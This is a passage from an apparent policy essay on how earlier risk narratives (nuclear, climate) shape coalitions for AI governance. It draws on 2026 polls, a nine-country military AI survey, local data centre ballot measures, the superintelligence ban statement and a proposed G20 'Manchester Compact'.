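No comparison group answered the questions twice without hearing the talk, and some attendees may have felt they should agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed before the talk that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who had heard the warnings and dismissed them probably did not attend, so the results provide little evidence of what would change their minds.

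## What the narratives mean for governance coalitions

People who dismiss warnings of extinction can still want rules for AI, because they may worry about jobs, fraud or electricity bills. Groups that back the same rule or institution for different reasons form a governance coalition. Earlier risk narratives could help or hinder such coalitions. Someone who reasons from nuclear war and someone who reasons from climate change may fear different things from AI, but they can form a coalition if they support the same rule.

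### How people agree without sharing a threat model

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same law because it shut down their competitors for a day. Both groups got what they wanted without having to agree about alcohol. Something similar happened with CFCs. Environmental groups wanted to save the ozone layer, and in 1986 the chemical company DuPont came out in favour of international limits, partly because it hoped to sell the substitutes. Historians disagree about how much that motive mattered.

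More generally, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 1995 that judges and citizens often agree on a particular outcome while disagreeing about the principle behind it, and that they can keep the agreement by leaving the principle unstated. A rule that AI companies must pass independent safety tests might likewise satisfy someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, someone who fears that AI systems will escape control, and a parent who distrusts chatbots.

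American opinion already looks like this. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Nine percent were opposed and the rest gave no opinion, so only 14% withheld support. The totals therefore set a minimum for each group in the poll:

smallest possible share of a group in favour = (size of group − 14) ÷ size of group.

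| Group | Share of adults | Smallest possible share in favour of the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about human survival | 25% | 44% |
| More worried about humans using AI to do harm | 52% | 73% |
| More worried about autonomous AI agents | 33% | 58% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | 81% |
| Some or a lot of trust in those leaders | 24% | 42% |

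Each minimum assumes that everyone who withheld support belonged to that one group, so the real figures are probably much higher. Even on that assumption, more than four in ten people who were unconcerned about survival wanted the standards, which means support does not depend on belief in any single threat model.

### When the agreement breaks down

The standards in that question had no named tester, pass mark or penalty, and specifying any of these would give somebody a reason to object. The same poll shows how support divides when people choose between remedies. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. More than three quarters of the public therefore backed one of these policies, but they were split between the two. Because 38% were very concerned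 about human survival and only 30% chose to stop, at least a fifth of the most concerned people did not choose to stop.

Different threat models can also lead to conflicting remedies. People who worry mainly about misuse tend to want companies to keep their best models closed, so that criminals cannot download them. People who worry that a few companies will become too powerful often want models that anyone can inspect and run. A campaign can keep both groups as long as it asks only for "safety", but it will lose one of them when a bill specifies who may publish a model.

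The political scientist Paul Sabatier argued in 1988 that coalitions last for a decade or more when their members share beliefs about what the problem is and what government should do about it. Groups that agree only on one measure would drift apart once it passes or fails. If Sabatier is right, an alliance of people with different AI threat models could pass a law but no longer exist when the law needs enforcing or updating.

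A narrative can also drive people away. Its effect on a coalition is

change in support = people it wins over − existing supporters it loses.

Comparing AI to an earlier risk might lose support. Some respondents rejected the 2023 statement on extinction because they thought nuclear war was worse. Campaigners who called AI "the next climate change" might win over some Democrats and lose Republicans, because the parties are far apart on climate policy. Nobody seems to have tested that message, and a campaign that tried it would need to measure the support it lost as well as the support it gained.

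Support for AI governance may also depend on whom a narrative blames. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 American survey to examine support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI. People who saw more risk tended to support both, as did people who trusted the government more, while people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. The data are old, but the pattern suggests a difficulty for the nuclear narrative, in which political leaders cause the danger. People who blame governments for an AI race may hesitate to put governments in charge of ending it.

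### What nuclear comparisons make thinkable

Nuclear history offers institutions that people can imagine copying. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, security strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The table lists some of the proposals alongside the difficulties raised in the same literature.

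| Nuclear precedent | Proposal for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | An international body that sets safety standards and inspects developers | Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules |
| Controls on uranium and plutonium | Controls on the advanced chips that train large models | Chips give off no radiation, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public |
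| The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | A few states hold the most advanced AI and share its benefits | It divides the world into those who have the technology and those who do not |
| The Baruch Plan of 1946, for international ownership of dangerous nuclear work | An international monopoly on the riskiest AI development | Rivals may see it as a way to preserve the leader's advantage |
| Licensing of nuclear reactors | Developers must show that a risk is below a set level before they proceed | Regulators cannot see how a model reaches its decisions |

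Critics say that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Besides the contrasts already described, they point out that AI development is hard to detect, that it moves faster than treaties do, and that no event has produced the kind of agreement about the danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is useful in three ways even if the cases are not alike. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing rivalry over AI precisely. It helps them see what is likely to fail, which they can sometimes learn from a difference between the cases. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously.

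Earlier risk narratives matter most to coalitions as precedents for cooperation. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to share control of atomic energy, and in 1946 the United States offered the United Nations a plan under which an international body would own the dangerous parts of the industry. The plan failed, but people who know about it may take an AI treaty more seriously than people who think states never give up weapons.

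The review is better evidence of what the analogy can do than of how often it misleads. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI, so researchers who considered the comparison and dropped it are mostly absent. The 43 works also show how specialists reason, but they don't test whether the public draws the same lessons. Regulation doesn't need the nuclear narrative, since the European Union based its AI Act largely on product safety law, as Hatz acknowledges.

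Two of the precedents illustrate how coalitions of states succeed or fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to keep the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted fewer nuclear states. Many countries without the bomb signed for other reasons and needed something in return, including access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the armed states would work towards disarmament.

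### What climate comparisons make thinkable

Climate change suggests a different set of institutions, beginning with the expert panel. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess published research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line, so countries that disagree about policy still endorse the same description of the problem. Several works in Hatz's review mention the IPCC as a model, usually in combination with others.

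AI now has expert bodies similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, chaired the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, which drew on experts nominated by about 30 countries. That August, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The IPCC's record is a reason to have modest hopes for these efforts. It has made it much harder for governments to deny climate science, but global emissions were higher in 2025 than when the IPCC began, and American political parties moved apart on climate change while it was publishing its reports. Its full assessments also take five to eight years, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

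Climate politics also popularised the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the principle shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to show that a system is safe before critics have to show that it is dangerous. Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, argued in 2005 that a strict version rules out every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Supporters of faster AI development make the same point when they say that delay would lead to deaths that AI-discovered medicines could prevent.

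Third, people may borrow the tactic of local opposition. Campaigners against fossil fuels have spent years fighting individual pipelines, coal mines and power stations, because a single project is easier to block than a global trend. AI has few physical targets like these, but data centres are an obvious one.

### Whether nuclear thinking favours restraint or racing

People can draw two conflicting lessons from the nuclear narrative. One is that rivals should agree to limit a dangerous technology. The other, familiar from deterrence, is that a country must not fall behind in it. Both appear in the literature Hatz reviews. Some authors want a treaty, while others adapt deterrence to AI, arguing that rival states would refrain from rushing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Most scholars avoid calling AI as a whole an arms race, but politicians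 use the phrase freely.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) preregistered the prediction that people who see more danger in AI would be less willing to let armed forces use it. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The six ratings formed one score from 1 to 7.

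The next table shows how much that score rose or fell when a person scored one point higher on each attitude, with the other attitudes, age, gender and education held constant.

| Attitude, also measured from 1 to 7 | Expected direction | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | Up | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | Up | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | Down | +0.10 |
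| International rules and cooperation work | Down | +0.10 |
| Machines should never decide over life and death | Down | −0.01, within the range of chance |
| Major powers behave responsibly | Down | −0.02, barely distinguishable from zero |

People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more. Moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top would add about 0.6 points of support. The effect was somewhat stronger for the defence system that kills without human intervention, which was also the least popular use in every country. Britain's average rating for that system, 3.89, was the only one below the middle of the scale.

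Jungherr and colleagues offer several explanations. People may fear AI because they think it is powerful, expect rival states to use it, and conclude that their own army needs it too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it is the Cold War's lesson about arms races. The risk questions may also partly measure how important people think AI is, and those who think it important may want their armed forces to have it. Or people who know more about AI may see more of both its benefits and its risks. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

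In the same survey, people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more, which fits the security dilemma. But people who believed that international rules work were also more supportive, although by the same reasoning they should have felt less need for new weapons. The study doesn't rule out that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which could explain both links that contradicted the predictions.

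The study tests nuclear thinking only indirectly, because respondents answered no questions about nuclear weapons. Its risk score also combined worries about lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential danger. People who fear a machine takeover might oppose military AI even if people who fear for their jobs do not. The results do count against the assumption that anyone alarmed by AI will join a coalition for military restraint. They also suggest that national history is a weak guide to support, since only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries.

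A rule requiring human control over lethal force probably has the best prospects across the nine countries, because removing the human reduced support in all of them. It would still allow an arms race, since a government could keep an officer in charge of every strike and buy AI as fast as it could.

Rivals can also agree on safety measures without slowing down. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. In an opinion article, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September on an "incident line" for AI emergencies, and argues that neither country intends to slow AI development.

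### The data centre votes of 3 November 2026

Americans have now voted directly on data centres, one part of the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). It described them all as restrictions, but about a third would have helped data centres. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, sorted the measures by content and found that voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of the 41.

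| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for instance on large sites only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month halt to construction | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning, voter approval, financial guarantees or a statement of opposition | 7 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support for data centres | 7 | Failed |
| Permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Failed |
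| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

The coalition crossed party lines. Eleven of the partial bans passed in Kansas and Ohio, which both voted for Trump in 2024. Adams County, a heavily Republican county in southern Ohio, adopted zoning for land outside its towns, a kind of regulation that rural voters often resist.

These voters were mostly worried about local harms. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists concerns about water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds energy bills and local control. Residents near sites that run on gas turbines also complain about air pollution. People can hold all these concerns without any view about what AI can do, and a town might have fought an aluminium smelter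 for the same reasons. The votes resemble local climate campaigns in method and in some of their complaints, but a voter could support a ban without believing in climate change.

These reasons come from what people told reporters and pollsters, because ballots do not record motives. The 41 places were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a project has already annoyed people. However, wider polling also found opposition to data centres. Trapnell reports an October Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones, and García Herrero cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building them.

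This opposition could help people who fear loss of control, even if they never mention that fear. Training the largest models takes enormous computing power, and García Herrero estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Development would slow if companies couldn't find enough sites elsewhere. But they may well find them, in which case a single town's ban would only change where a project is built.

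People worried about superintelligence and people living near data centres would disagree over the details. Supporters of nuclear-style controls want large data centres to register their chips and admit inspectors. Inspections wouldn't address the neighbours' objections, because the data centres would still use water and raise demand for electricity. If a company offered to pay everyone's electricity bills, many neighbours might drop their opposition, but the offer would do nothing to reduce the risks from superintelligence.

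### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Its supporters were unusually varied. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the American armed forces; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; five Nobel laureates; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

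The call's signatories could fear different things. According to Fortune's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, its preamble lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete and losing freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and possible extinction. That covers almost every AI threat model, and a signatory could care about only one. Unlike the 2023 statement, the call itself names no older danger, so signatories did not have to accept a comparison with nuclear war.

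The demand is that governments not lift the ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This combines a prohibition like those in arms control with the precautionary principle, because the ban stays in place until its opponents meet the burden of proof.

The two conditions also serve different members of the coalition. Scientific agreement about safety addresses the fear of losing control, but it would do little for people who expect AI to take their jobs, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do that. The second condition lets them refuse as voters, and a religious objector who thinks no one should build superintelligence could use it the same way.

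The call's brevity helped it attract many signatures, but it does not define how many scientists make a consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or who would enforce the ban. Signatories are most likely to divide over national security. Someone with Mullen's military background might support a worldwide ban that inspectors could verify but oppose one that bound only American companies, while a campaigner who sees the companies as the main danger might welcome an American ban as a start. Signing was also easy, since nobody had to vote for a budget, accept an inspector or give up a lead over a rival.

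### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI could soon develop faster than people's ability to control it. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

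- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The threat model behind the proposal is loss of control. Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", although the institute also said it was "highly uncertain" about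 where development was heading.

Burnham also raised misuse. He told the committee that AI tools had helped attackers disrupt the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He could point to an attack that had already affected people's benefits and pensions, while self-improving AI was still a forecast. The fourth guardrail covers misuse, so a government that cares only about hackers could sign the same text.

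Britain is still trying to build a coalition. When Burnham announced the plan, no other G20 government had committed to it, though he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and planned to speak to Sam Altman. Canada is a likely ally. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Canada would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

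China might accept some of the wording. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Xi and Burnham may mean very different things by the phrase. Human control can mean that an engineer can shut a system down, that an officer approves a strike, or that a state supervises what chatbots tell its citizens. The phrase can hold a coalition together during negotiations, but inspectors would need to know which meaning to check.

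The obstacle is a government whose main threat model is losing a race. At the same talks, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security, and that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 1 September, before the month's warnings about AI, an American official had said Washington would ask the G20 not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. A government that sees the danger as falling behind will treat a shared limit as part of that danger unless it believes the limit binds its rival equally. The Baruch Plan failed for much the same reason, with the roles reversed.

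The compact is less demanding than nuclear arms control. Its guardrails include openness and outside checks, but no ceiling on development and no penalty. That makes it easier to sign, and a penalty would be hard to apply anyway because the G20 cannot compel its members. Stan points out that the wording G20 governments agree on can still become a reference point for national laws. Britain has chosen to wait for that wording and, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

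### Whether broad support moves officials

Large majorities back the kind of rules Burnham proposes. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. But few voters had put AI among their top issues that June, and officials risk little by ignoring a large majority if hardly anyone votes on the subject. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since he took office in July. That is one politician's impression, but such impressions of what voters care about may affect policy as much as polls do.

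Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found in 1983 that when American public opinion and policy both changed, they moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time. Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review of 30 studies that opinion usually affects policy, and does so more on subjects the public considers important. But in 2014, Martin Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups.

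How much attention voters pay to AI may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2011 book, Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on subjects few voters follow, because lawmakers hear mainly from companies, but loses this advantage when the public starts paying attention. AI companies have money, expertise and access, so on Culpepper's account the 86% would matter little until more people made AI a priority.

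Experiments can isolate the effect of public opinion, and some of the most relevant concern the use of force. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo told some members of the Israeli parliament that the public supported a military strike and told others that the public opposed it. Support was 16 points higher in the first group. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found a 19-point difference when they told British MPs about public support for military patrols in the South China Sea.

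Researchers extended this method to nuclear weapons between October 2024 and January 2025, with 103 British MPs and 826 government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants imagined advising their country's leader after an Iranian chemical attack on its troops. Their briefing included an invented poll showing either that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response or that 81% opposed one. The table shows the share of participants likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

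| Participants | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% |

The difference for the MPs fell just short of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. The invented poll made much less difference when the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack. So officials may give some weight to what the public wants even on very grave decisions, though more in some circumstances than in others.

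These results probably overstate the effect that AI polls will have. The experiments showed people a poll and asked for a decision minutes later, while a real lawmaker has to notice the poll, believe it and care. Field experiments on whether polling information reaches and influences lawmakers have had mixed results. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters on a spending proposal and gave a random half of state representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered reports on constituents' opinions to a much larger number of American officials. Few looked at the reports, and access to them did not make officials' beliefs about their voters more accurate.

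No experiment of this kind seems to have covered AI. The record of 2026 is mixed. The US government opposed new international oversight in September and still did in November, despite the polls, although it could answer that Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted standards for companies, not a new global body. Voters could pass limits on data centres themselves, and some politicians followed them. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 local measures, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but Democrats gained seats across the country that day, so his victory does not show that the issue won him votes.
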